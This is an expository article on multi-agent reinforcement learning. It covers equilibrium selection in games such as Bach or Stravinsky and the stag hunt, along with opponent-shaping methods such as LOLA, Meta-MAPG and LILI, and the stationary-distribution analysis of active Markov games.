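# Multi-agent learning that accounts for other agents' limiting policies, and equilibrium selection

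## Games between agents that are still learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any decision-maker with a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program or a player in a board game. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. When several agents do this at once, each one's actions become part of the experience the others learn from, so an agent's behaviour today can permanently change how the others behave.

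Many learning methods ignore this influence, and most of the rest account for it only over the next few changes in the other agents' behaviour. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent should instead try to influence the behaviour the others eventually settle into as they learn. Understanding this proposal and its motivation requires a little game theory and two standard learning rules.

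### Four games

In the simplest kind of game, each agent picks an action without seeing the others' choices, and a table sets each agent's reward. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game for a finite or infinite number of rounds and can see what happened in earlier rounds. A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a state of the world that the agents' actions can change, such as the positions of robots on a warehouse floor. A repeated game is a Markov game with only one state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a Markov game as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a rule for the starting state, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a in state s.

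A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives a probability for each action in each state, written π(a | s; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that learning changes. In a repeated game, a policy can also react to the past. Kim and colleagues allow this by treating the previous round's joint action as the current state, which is enough to express tit-for-tat, the policy of copying the other agent's last action.

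Four two-agent tables recur throughout the subject. In each cell the first number is the reward of agent i, who picks the row, and the second is the reward of agent j, who picks the column. Bach or Stravinsky is about two people who want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one:

| Bach or Stravinsky | j plays B | j plays S |
|---|---|---|
| i plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| i plays S | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

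In the prisoner's dilemma each agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and defecting pays better whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | j plays C | j plays D |
|---|---|---|
| i plays C | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| i plays D | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Matching pennies is pure conflict. Agent i wins if the two coins show the same face and j wins if they differ:

| Matching pennies | j plays heads | j plays tails |
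|---|---|---|
| i plays heads | 1, -1 | -1, 1 |
| i plays tails | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |

The stag hunt has no conflict of interest at all, only a danger. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | j hunts stag | j hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| i hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| i hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

(Versions differ in the details. Albrecht and colleagues, for instance, pay 2 each when both hunt hare.)

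### Equilibria, and ways of ranking them

Write U_i(π_i, π_−i) for the reward agent i can expect when it follows policy π_i and the other agents follow π_−i. A best response to π_−i is any policy that makes this number as large as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so that for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′,

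U_i(π_i′, π_−i) ≤ U_i(π_i, π_−i).

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The definition does not cover cases where one agent's change leads the others to change their policies too, and those cases matter for much of what follows.

Played once, the prisoner's dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents defect. Matching pennies also has one, in which both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability and have an expected payoff of zero. Bach or Stravinsky has three. In two of them, the agents make the same choice, either (B, B) or (S, S). In the third, each agent plays its own favourite with probability 2/3, and because they often choose differently, each earns an average of only 2/3 per round (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*). The stag hunt also has three equilibria, two without randomness,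 in which both agents hunt stag or both hunt hare, and one mixed.

Repeating a game can create many more equilibria, because agents' policies can now include rewards and punishments. Folk theorems describe the infinitely repeated case. Roughly, if the agents are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for any achievable set of payoffs that gives each agent at least what it could still get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition.

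Because there are so many equilibria, it helps to be able to compare them. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it gives at least one agent a higher payoff and no agent a lower one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection, which is why the game is a dilemma. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does, as (stag, stag) does in the stag hunt.

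Risk dominance, introduced by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, picks out the safer choice for an agent unsure of what the other will do. For games of this size, the test multiplies together what each agent would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons (stag, stag) loses 4 − 3 = 1, giving a product of 1. A hunter who abandons (hare, hare) loses 3 − 0 = 3, giving a product of 9, so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. Hare is the safer choice because hunting stag has a higher expected payoff only if the other hunter will join in with probability above 3/4.

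Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects an equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent prefers a different equilibrium, so neither is payoff-dominant. Neither is risk-dominant because the product of the agents' losses from deviating is 2 × 1 at both. If the agents end up at one concert rather than the other, the reason must be how they behaved while learning.

### Two ways to learn

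Q-learning keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ shrinks the value of rewards that come later. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some small probability ε it picks at random, in case a neglected action has become the better one.

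Gradient learning skips the estimates and adjusts the policy directly. The agent works out, usually from samples, how a small change in each parameter would affect its expected reward, then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that increases it. In Bach or Stravinsky, let p be the probability that i plays B and q the probability that j does. Agent j expects pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) per round, and the slope of this in q is 3p − 2. So j drifts towards B when i plays B more than two-thirds of the time, and towards S when i plays B less often than that. Similarly, i drifts towards B when q is above 1/3.

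In their usual form, both rules produce a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward as if the other agents' policies were fixed. The slope 3p − 2 is calculated with p held constant, even though p may change in response to q.

### Why the environment will not hold still

Q-learning assumes a fixed environment. When that assumption holds, as it can for a single agent, Q-learning finds an optimal policy under suitable conditions. The assumption fails when other agents are also learning. In Bach or Stravinsky, agent i's expected payoff from playing B is 2q, where q is the probability that agent j plays B. If j plays B 5% of the time, B is worth 0.1 to i. If j later plays B 95% of the time, B is worth 1.9, so i's earlier estimate is too low by a factor of nineteen, even though the payoff table is the same and i has seen nothing change except j's actions. This problem is called non-stationarity.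 Each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behavior changes as they learn.

In matching pennies, the slope of i's reward in its own probability of heads is positive when j favours heads, while the slope of j's reward in its own probability of heads is negative when i favours heads. So i moves towards j's policy and j moves away from i's, and with small steps the pair of policies circles the fair-coin equilibrium instead of settling on it. More generally, the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge are not enough when other agents are also learning. Albrecht and colleagues report that the known guarantees for multi-agent learning cover only restricted kinds of game, and that some of the best-known ones apply only to two agents with two actions each.

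Other agents' policies change through a structured learning process, not through easily approximated noise, as Huh and Mohapatra (2023) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. That process depends partly on an agent's own actions, because the others learn from rounds in which it took part. The agent cannot edit their parameters directly, but it supplies some of the data they learn from. An agent that treats the others as a source of drift and keeps adapting can cope with the changes, but it misidentifies their cause.

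### Holding out for Bach

Suppose that i and j play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, and that j is a Q-learner that currently estimates a higher value for S and so nearly always plays it. The best response for i is S, which earns it a reward of 1 per round, while B earns 0. A naive i soon learns this and switches to S. Neither agent then gains by switching alone, and i keeps earning 1 per round.

Suppose i plays B anyway. In a simple example, j has a single state, no concern for the future and a learning rate of 0.5, and starts with Q(S) = 2 and Q(B) = 0. Each time j plays S against B, it earns nothing and Q(S) halves, to 1, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. This alone doesn't make j switch, because Q(S) stays above zero and Q(B) is still zero. But eventually j picks B at random and earns 1, which raises Q(B) to 0.5. Q(B) is now higher than Q(S), so j plays B by choice and Q(B) climbs towards 1. The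 two agents are now at (B, B), and i earns 2 per round instead of 1.

The Q-learner that Kim and colleagues use in this game has the same learning rate but explores with probability 0.05 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The discount factor makes it slower to abandon S, because when it expects good rounds ahead, it lowers its estimate of S by only about a twentieth after each miss, rather than by half. It still switches to B eventually. A gradient learner also switches to B, and it doesn't need a lucky exploratory move if it can compute its slope exactly, since at p = 1 the slope 3p − 2 equals 1 and points towards B.

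If i holds out, it loses one unit of reward in every round of the wait and gains one in every round afterwards. Whether holding out is worthwhile depends on how long the wait lasts and how heavily i discounts the future, but a naive learner never compares the initial loss with the later gain.

The idea predates the current methods. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) called Q-learners "followers" and paired them with a "leader" named Bully, which always plays the action that gives it the highest reward when the follower best-responds. They ran each pairing 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged the rewards over the last 5,000 rounds. One of their games was chicken, where an agent that stands firm against one that yields gets 3.5 and the yielder gets 1.5, while two that stand firm get 1 each and two that yield get 3 each. Bully averaged 3.375 in this game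 against a one-state Q-learner. Two such Q-learners playing each other averaged 2.452, but rewards varied widely between runs because each run tended to settle with one agent standing firm and the other yielding.

Their assurance game, which is similar to the stag hunt, is perhaps more informative because the leader's persistence helps both players. Each player gets 3 at the good equilibrium and 1 at the poor one. Bully and a one-state Q-learner earned 2.850, while two one-state Q-learners averaged 1.431 with a standard deviation of 0.760. Littman and Stone attribute the latter result to the learners coordinating without a particular bias toward either equilibrium, but the figures look more lopsided than that. They are about what would result if a quarter of the runs ended at the good equilibrium and the rest at the poor one. The averages cover only the final rounds, so they leave out any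 payoff the leader gave up while it waited.

Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proved a related result about uncoupled learning rules, which take no account of the other players' payoffs. If an uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game, a player has no incentive to adopt it. A player whose opponent uses a rule of this kind does better by teaching the opponent. The teacher can secure at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff, which is what a player gets by committing to a strategy first and letting the other respond. In Bach or Stravinsky, that payoff is 2 for whichever agent leads.

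Either agent, but not both, can get its preferred outcome by holding out for it. If i holds out for Bach while j holds out for Stravinsky, each earns zero for as long as they both persist. Littman and Stone noticed the same problem in chicken, where two clever opponents end up competing to put off learning the longest. Holding out works against an agent that adapts, so i has to know or guess that j adapts.

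### Where learning ends

For an agent that cares about where everyone's learning ends, deciding how to act in games like these is a form of equilibrium selection, the old game theory problem of which of several equilibria the players will reach, or ought to. Two naive learners in Bach or Stravinsky will normally end up at the same concert, and which one depends on their starting policies, their learning rates and the luck of their early experiments. An agent that understands how the other learns can partly choose the outcome through the rewards it lets the other experience as it learns.

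The same question arises in the stag hunt, but without the conflict. Both hunters prefer (stag, stag), but early in learning, when each acts more or less at random, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Both drift towards hare, and each step one takes lowers the other's expected payoff from stag. A hunter that kept hunting stag would earn nothing in each round where its partner caught a hare, but it would also give its partner the only kind of experience that could teach it to hunt stag.

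Equilibrium selection does not cover every case. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the important question is which player gains while the policies keep changing. Kim and colleagues note that other agents may learn in flawed or biased ways, and that a rational player facing such agents might steer towards an outcome that gives it a higher reward than any equilibrium would.

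## Methods that look a few updates ahead

An agent that holds out for Bach relies on a forecast of how the other agent will learn. Researchers first built learning rules that forecast a single update, and later extended the forecasts to several updates.

The naive gradient update makes no forecast at all. Write f_i(θ_i, θ_j) for agent i's expected reward when the two policies have parameters θ_i and θ_j, and ∇_i for the slope with respect to θ_i. A naive learner repeats

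θ_i ← θ_i + δ ∇_i f_i(θ_i, θ_j),

where δ is a small step size. The rule covers no updates by j, and i needs to know about j only how its current policy affects i's reward.

### Responding to the other's next policy

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, kept this rule but calculated the slope at the policy that j was about to adopt:

θ_i ← θ_i + δ ∇_i f_i(θ_i, θ_j + α ∇_j f_j(θ_i, θ_j)).

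Agent i predicts that agent j will move along its current gradient with step size α. Agent i treats this predicted step as a constant when computing its own gradient.

In matching pennies, predicting the other agent's next policy stops the endless circling. Let p and q be the probabilities that i and j play heads. Agent i's naive slope is 4q − 2 and j's is 2 − 4p. If i uses its prediction of q instead of the current value, its slope becomes 4q − 2 − 16α(p − 1/2). The new term pulls p back towards 1/2, a similar term in j's slope does the same for q, and the policies spiral in to the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2. Zhang and Lesser proved that in any game with two players and two actions, policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if α and the step size are small enough, even if only one player predicts. The earlier guarantee for two naive gradient learners covered only their average payoffs.

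Predicting too far ahead can keep agents from coordinating. Suppose i is playing B and j is playing S in Bach or Stravinsky, so both earn nothing. Each agent's payoff has a slope of size 1 towards the other's choice. If α is above 1/3, i predicts that j will soon play B more than a third of the time, which makes B the better choice for i, so i keeps playing B. By the same reasoning, j keeps playing S. The two can remain there indefinitely, although either would gain by switching alone. Zhang and Lesser's conditions on α rule this case out.

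The rule needs j's current policy and its slope, or the payoffs needed to calculate the slope. A practical version uses only the agent's own rewards and replaces the forecast with a rough approximation. A larger α adds no computation but makes the forecast less reliable. In both versions, i adjusts to where j is heading without accounting for how i's own policy influences j's path.

### Changing the other's next policy

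Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added that consideration. Their method, known as LOLA, starts from the reward that i would earn after one naive update by the others:

f_i(θ_i, θ_−i + α ∇f_−i(θ)),

where θ stands for everyone's parameters and ∇f_−i for the slope that each of the other agents follows. The predicted step depends on θ_i, and LOLA differentiates through that dependence. With one other agent, the update is approximately

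θ_i ← θ_i + δ [ ∇_i f_i + α (∇_j f_i)ᵀ ∇_i∇_j f_j ].

The first term is the naive slope. In the second, ∇_j f_i measures how much i gains when j's parameters change, and ∇_i∇_j f_j measures how a change in i's parameters would alter j's next step. Their product moves i towards policies that make j learn in a direction that benefits i. Foerster and colleagues left out a further term, the correction used in policy prediction. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored it in a method with better convergence.

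In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term does nothing if policies cannot react to the past. Cooperating lowers j's reward by exactly 1 whatever i does, so i cannot change j's slope. Now suppose policies can depend on the previous round, and i is more likely to cooperate after j has cooperated than after j has defected. Call the difference in probability d. Cooperating still lowers j's reward by 1 now, but raises its expected reward in the next round by 2d. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, j does better by cooperating once d is above about 0.52. Agent i gains 2 whenever j cooperates rather than defects, so the extra term raises d, and i's policy moves towards tit-for-tat.

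In 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that the probability of tit-for-tat was 81% for pairs of LOLA agents and 21% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while the naive pairs averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so the naive learner would do better by switching to LOLA.

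LOLA looks one update ahead and assumes that j is a naive learner with a known step size. It also needs j's parameters and a way to calculate or estimate j's rewards. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from play, Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, and the average reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell to −1.17. An agent that cannot see j's parameters can fit a model to j's actions, but this adds error. In a grid game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurts that agent, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% of the time when they used fitted models.

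### Always one level too simple

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Foerster and colleagues considered a higher-order version, which assumes that the other agent uses LOLA. This requires third derivatives, and estimates of these from sampled play are usually too noisy to be practical, so they tested it only with exact derivatives. The higher-order agent had no advantage against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned −1.17 and the LOLA agent earned −1.14, while two LOLA agents playing each other earned −1.04 each.

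Adding further orders does not remove the problem, because an agent of any order correctly models only an agent one order below it. Two agents of the same order therefore always model each other incorrectly. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, point out that the look-ahead is also inconsistent because it updates the other agent's parameters but holds the agent's own fixed, even though both are learning.

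*COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped in return. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, LOLA adds 3α(3p − 1) to i's naive slope of 3q − 1, where p and q are now the probabilities of playing B. If i is playing B and j is playing S, i's slope is −1 + 6α. Above α = 1/6, i therefore keeps playing B, and by the same calculation j keeps playing S. Policy prediction also gets stuck there, but only when α is above 1/3. *COLA* trains a neural network to predict updates that match the ones the agents actually make. This addresses the first inconsistency but does not lengthen the look-ahead.

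### A chain of updates by both sides

Meta-MAPG, introduced by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the look-ahead to a fixed number of updates, L, and includes the agent's own learning. Agent i chooses its starting parameters. Both agents then play a batch of K episodes, update their policies and play again, until each has made L updates. The objective is the sum of i's expected rewards after each update, averaged over the starting policies of the agents it might meet. Much of the same team later proposed the limiting view.

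The gradient of this sum has three parts. The first is the usual effect of i's starting policy on its first batch of play. The second, the own-learning term, measures how the starting policy affects i's later policies. The third, the peer-learning term, measures how it affects the other agent's later policies, much as LOLA's extra term does for a single update.

A small zero-sum game shows why the third part, the peer-learning term, matters. Each agent's policy is a single number, i's reward is θ_i θ_j, and j's is −θ_i θ_j. Suppose j starts at 1, both agents make one naive update with step size 0.75, and i adjusts its starting point to maximize its reward after that update. Starting at 0 would earn i 0.75. If i follows the full gradient, it ends up starting at about 0.29 and earns 0.81. If it leaves out the peer-learning term, it ends up starting at 1.33, where j's update takes θ_j to exactly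 zero and i earns nothing. Kim, Liu and colleagues similarly found that, without the term, performance got worse as training went on.

The experiments used chains of seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and chains of two in a simulated running robot whose front and back legs were separate agents. In rock-paper-scissors, the trained agent learned to lose slightly at first to win more later in the chain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to cooperate at first and then defect while the other agent was still trying to cooperate. The objective places no value on the state the other agent is in after the seventh update. In the running robot, where both agents shared one reward, the peer-learning term made little difference.

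During training, Meta-MAPG needs the other agent's parameters or a fitted model of them, and using a fitted model lowers its performance. Once trained, it uses only its own observations and rewards. It also assumes that the other agent makes naive gradient updates. Smaller batches make the updates noisier and the other agent harder to influence, and total reward generally fell as Kim, Liu and colleagues reduced the batch size K from 64 to 4. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that gradients taken through many updates can explode because learning amplifies small disturbances, and that the problem is worse when the gradients also pass through another agent's learning.

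### Predicting the other's next strategy

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, avoided differentiating through the other agent's updates altogether. Their method, LILI, divides play into interactions of fixed length and describes the other agent's policy in each one by a short list of numbers, its latent strategy. A neural network reads the agent's record of the last interaction and predicts the latent strategy for the next. A second network uses that prediction to forecast the states and rewards that follow, and the errors in these forecasts train both networks. The agent's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input, and standard reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

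Σ γⁿ × (total reward in interaction n).

The sum runs over all future interactions, so the agent has a reason to steer the other agent toward a strategy that will be more convenient later. Xie and colleagues tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker aimed away from where the blocker had last stood, and the blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. With LILI, the blocker drew 41% of shots to the left and averaged a reward of 1.15 per interaction. A version that considered only the current interaction faced an even spread of shots and averaged 1.0.

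LILI doesn't require the other agent's parameters, rewards or learning rules, but it assumes that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an interaction and that recent play is enough to predict its next strategy. In a simulated chase, Xie and colleagues made the target's movements depend on the last N interactions and gave LILI all N as input. Its average reward fell from −0.72 at N = 1 to −1.74 at N = 5 and −4.49 at N = 11, not far above the −5.16 of an agent that ignored the target's strategy.

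In these experiments, LILI trained against agents that switched strategies by fixed rules. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learners may be less predictable, which matters for equilibrium selection among learners because a Q-learner's next choice can depend on many earlier rounds.

### Two kinds of short sight

Kim and colleagues argued in 2022 that all these ways of influencing other learners are myopic. They objected to methods that count only a few updates and ignore everything afterwards, as LOLA and Meta-MAPG do, and to methods that discount the future, as LILI does. Discounting gives a method an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps when γ is 0.9. LILI's sum has infinitely many terms, however, so their statement that all the earlier methods account for only a finite number of updates is not literally true of it. LOLA also has a discount factor, but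 it applies to rounds played with fixed policies and doesn't affect how many updates the agent considers.

Suppose i and j have settled on Stravinsky, and j is a naive gradient learner with a step size of 0.05. If i switches to Bach and stays there, j's probability of playing Bach rises by 0.05 with each update. Agent i's reward per round drops to zero, then climbs by 0.1 per update until it reaches 2 after twenty updates. Staying with Stravinsky would give it 1 per round throughout.

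An agent i that looks one update ahead compares 0.1 for Bach with 1 for Stravinsky and stays at Stravinsky. Over seven updates, the totals are 2.8 for Bach and 7 for Stravinsky. Bach first comes out ahead at twenty updates, by 21 to 20. If i instead counts every future update but discounts each by 0.9, Bach is worth 7.9 and Stravinsky 10. At 0.95, Bach is worth 24.4 and Stravinsky 20. A chain that is too short or a discount factor that is too low can therefore keep i at Stravinsky.

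Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also make the first objection in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They list LOLA's attention to immediate effects among its main limitations and say that its refinements share these limitations. They describe M-FOS, which learns a policy for changing policies, as a response.

A short look-ahead can have lasting effects because the agent repeats it at every update. Pairs of LOLA agents often end up at tit-for-tat even though each looks only one update ahead. Looking ahead can also change the outcome in Bach or Stravinsky if i starts by playing B and j starts by playing S. With step sizes of 0.05, two naive learners shift away from their preferred actions at the same rate and drift towards the low-payoff mixed equilibrium. If i uses LOLA with α also set to 0.05, it shifts more slowly, and j switches to Bach.

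This does not help if i starts at Stravinsky. While i plays Stravinsky, it loses when j plays Bach, so LOLA's extra term pushes i further from Bach. To reach the better equilibrium, i would have to make a large change that lowers its reward for the next several updates.

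## Describing where joint learning ends

An agent deciding whether to hold out for Bach has to work out where the other agent's learning will lead. Kim and colleagues make this question well defined by including the agents' learning rules in the game. They define an active Markov game as the list ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Θ, U⟩. The first five items are the agents, states, joint actions, transition function and reward functions of an ordinary Markov game. Θ is the set of possible joint policy parameters, and U contains each agent's update function.

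Agent i's update function, U_i(θ_i′ | θ_i, τ_i), gives the probability that its parameters change from θ_i to θ_i′ after it experiences the transition τ_i = (s, a, r_i, s′), which records the state, the joint action, i's own reward and the next state. At every step the agents act, the state changes and all the agents update. The next state and joint policy depend only on the current ones, so the pair (s, θ) follows a Markov chain, a random process with no memory beyond its present position. Its transition probabilities are

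P(s′, θ′ | s, θ) = Σ_a π(a | s; θ) T(s′ | s, a) U(θ′ | θ, τ).

Agent i influences the others' learning through a, which is part of τ. The rule P that governs how the policies change is fixed, so the environment is stationary once the policies are included in the state.

The construction also appears in work on pricing algorithms. *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (Kerzreho, 2025) combines the learners' real-valued parameters and the game's state into one chain. As updates become smaller and more frequent, the path of the parameters approaches the solution of a differential equation. The equation describes any fixed stretch of learning but not where learning ends, and Kerzreho notes that standard algorithms are not guaranteed to reach a fixed point.

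### Resting points and cycles

A Markov chain with finitely many positions eventually enters a closed class, a set of positions that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The class may be a single position, a cycle, or a larger set in which the chain wanders at random. Kim and colleagues describe all of these with a stationary k-periodic distribution,

μ_k(s, θ | s₀, θ₀, ℓ).

This is the long-run probability of finding state s and joint policy θ, given the starting pair and the position ℓ in a cycle of length k, where ℓ is the remainder when the time t is divided by k. (Their formula applies from t = 0, which is only right if play starts inside the cycle, so it makes more sense as a statement about large t.) Averaging over the k positions gives a distribution μ̄ that one more step of play and learning leaves unchanged:

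μ̄(s′, θ′) = Σ μ̄(s, θ) P(s′, θ′ | s, θ).

In matching pennies, suppose each agent always plays the best reply to the other's last action. Agent i copies j's last choice, and j plays the opposite of i's. From (H, H) they move to (H, T), then (T, T), then (T, H), then back to (H, H), so k = 4. At each position in the cycle, μ₄ puts all its probability on one pair of policies, while μ̄ gives each of the four pairs a probability of 1/4. Each agent wins two of the four rounds, so its average payoff is zero.

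If the agents start at (H, T), they go through the same cycle one step ahead. The averages are the same, but μ₄ differs at every ℓ. This dependence on the starting point doesn't occur when an outside clock sets the cycle. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) considers chains that rotate through a fixed list of transition rules, and under suitable conditions these settle into the same cycle of distributions from any start.

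Cycles can also be good for both agents. In their follow-up paper, Kim and colleagues give an example from the game Bach or Stravinsky, where the agents switch to S after playing (B, B) and back to B after (S, S). This cycle has period 2 and gives each agent an average payoff of 3/2.

The definition also allows k to go to infinity, for learning that never repeats. A finite chain always has a finite period, but learning with real-valued parameters may never repeat. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) examines a two-state version of matching pennies in which the agents swap roles when the state changes. Learning in this game can be chaotic without exploration, but exploration can suppress the chaos and lead the agents to a mixed equilibrium.

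### A limit worked out by hand

Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky agent i plays B with a fixed probability p. Agent j always has a definite choice of concert, and after each round it adopts i's last action with probability q and otherwise keeps its own. The only thing that changes is j's policy, which moves from S to B with probability qp and from B to S with probability q(1 − p). If x_t is the probability that j plays B in round t, then

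x_{t+1} = (1 − q) x_t + qp, and so x_t = p + (1 − q)^t (x₀ − p).

The last term shrinks to zero whenever q is above zero, so in the limit j plays B with probability p. Its choice depends only on i's earlier actions, so within any one round the two choices are independent. They both play B with probability p², which pays i 2, and both play S with probability (1 − p)², which pays i 1. Agent i's long-run average is therefore

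2p² + (1 − p)².

This is 2 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0, with a minimum of 2/3 at p = 1/3. Mixing hurts i because j ends up mixing too, and the two then often go to different concerts.

The answer doesn't depend on q or j's starting policy unless q is 0, in which case j never learns and its starting policy matters. If i always plays B and j starts at S, j takes 10 rounds on average to switch when q is 0.1, and 10,000 rounds when q is 0.0001. Agent i's long-run average is 2 in both cases.

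Knowing this formula does not guarantee that i will find the best policy. The slope of the average in p is 6p − 2, which is negative below p = 1/3, so an agent that starts at p = 0.3 and climbs the slope will end at p = 0, the worse of the two ends. A naive learner facing a j that has already settled at its limit has a slope of 3p − 1, so at every p, accounting for j's learning makes i move twice as fast in the same direction. To get from p = 0.3 to p = 1, i would have to compare policies that are far apart, not just follow the local slope.

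### When the starting point decides the outcome

In the example above, i can always draw j back towards either concert by mixing, but other learners can get stuck. Kim and colleagues calculated the best average reward i could achieve in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner with various starting estimates. When the Q-learner was greedy, always taking the action with the higher estimate and never exploring, some starting estimates allowed i a high reward and others limited i to −2.

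For example, suppose j has a discount factor of 0.9 and starts with estimates of −10 for defecting and −25 for cooperating. Agent j never gets less than −2 per round for defecting, so its estimate for defecting can't fall below −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. It therefore never tries cooperating, whatever i does, and the best i can do is defect and get −2 per round. If j's estimate for cooperating starts at −15 instead, i can defect until j's estimate for defecting drops below −15, and then cooperate. Agent j now cooperates too and gets −1 per round, so its estimate for cooperating rises towards −10, and i can get −1 per round for good.

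In Markov chain terms, there is more than one closed class, and the starting point affects which one the agents enter. But when Kim and colleagues gave agent j a learning rule that is greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE), agent i's best average reward was the same for all the starting estimates. A GLIE learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, but explores less and less, so its behaviour approaches the greedy policy.

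### Using noise to forget the start

Kim and colleagues generalise this by adding noise of size ε to the update functions and letting ε shrink to zero over time. They assume that the noise makes an agent's policies communicate, meaning that the agent has a positive probability of getting from any policy to any other in a finite number of steps. They also assume that the game's states communicate.

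If only agent i's updates are noisy, the result is called a self-stable periodic distribution. It may depend on the other agents' starting policies but is supposed not to depend on the starting state or on i's starting policy. If every agent's updates are noisy, the result is called a jointly-stable periodic distribution, which should not depend on any starting conditions.

The claim in the self-stable definition is too strong. Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky, j begins undecided, copies i's first action, and never switches. Later noise in i's policy can't change j's choice, so the outcome depends on i's first action.

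For the jointly-stable case, Kim and colleagues prove that the distribution is unique. They use a result from Wicks and Greenwald's *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* (2012) that a finite Markov chain with exactly one closed class has exactly one stationary distribution. If transition probabilities behave like powers of ε, these stationary distributions approach a single limit as ε goes to zero. Kim and colleagues then show by contradiction that the noisy game has only one closed class. If it had two, either the policies or the states would have to split into groups that cannot reach each other, and the assumptions rule out both.

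A small example shows what the noise does. Suppose learning can rest at X or Y. One mistake moves the agents from X to Y, two simultaneous mistakes move them back, and each mistake has probability ε. Without noise, they stay wherever they start. With noise, the long-run share of time at Y is

ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which is 0.91 when ε is 0.1, 0.99 when it is 0.01, and 1 in the limit, wherever the agents began. Vanishing noise therefore also selects among equilibria, according to how many mistakes it takes to leave each one.

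The proof has a gap, because policies and states that communicate separately may not communicate jointly. For example, if two agents in Bach or Stravinsky both switch concerts after every round, whatever happens, each can get from either policy to the other. But agents that start together stay together and average 3/2, while agents that start apart stay apart and earn nothing, so the joint chain has two closed classes. Noise that can move each agent to any of its policies in one step, or leave it where it is, removes the problem. Even then, only the average distribution μ̄ is guaranteed to be unique, since a chain with one closed class can still have a cycle whose timing depends on the start. But μ̄ is enough to determine the long-run average reward.

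### What the learner is allowed to remember

The update function takes only the current parameters and the latest transition as inputs. Basic Q-learning fits this form if θ includes the whole table of estimates. Many modern learners don't fit it directly, because they train again on old transitions stored in a replay buffer or use momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into the next update. FURTHER, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues built on this model, also trains from a replay buffer.

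The usual remedy is to count everything the learner stores as part of θ. Wicks and Greenwald do this for a learning rule in which each player responds to a random sample of the other's last m moves. With two players, two actions each and m = 4, the chain has 2⁸ = 256 positions. With m = 100, it would have 2²⁰⁰. The theory still applies, but another agent must predict the effect of stored experience it may never have seen. The noise must also connect these larger memories as well as the policies.

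### Whether every policy can be reached

The theorem allows positions that the chain leaves for good, as long as there is only one closed class, so uniqueness doesn't require communication in both directions. For example, a Q-learner in Bach or Stravinsky might start with an estimate of 100 for one action. With rewards of at most 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, its estimates can never return to 100 once they have fallen below it.

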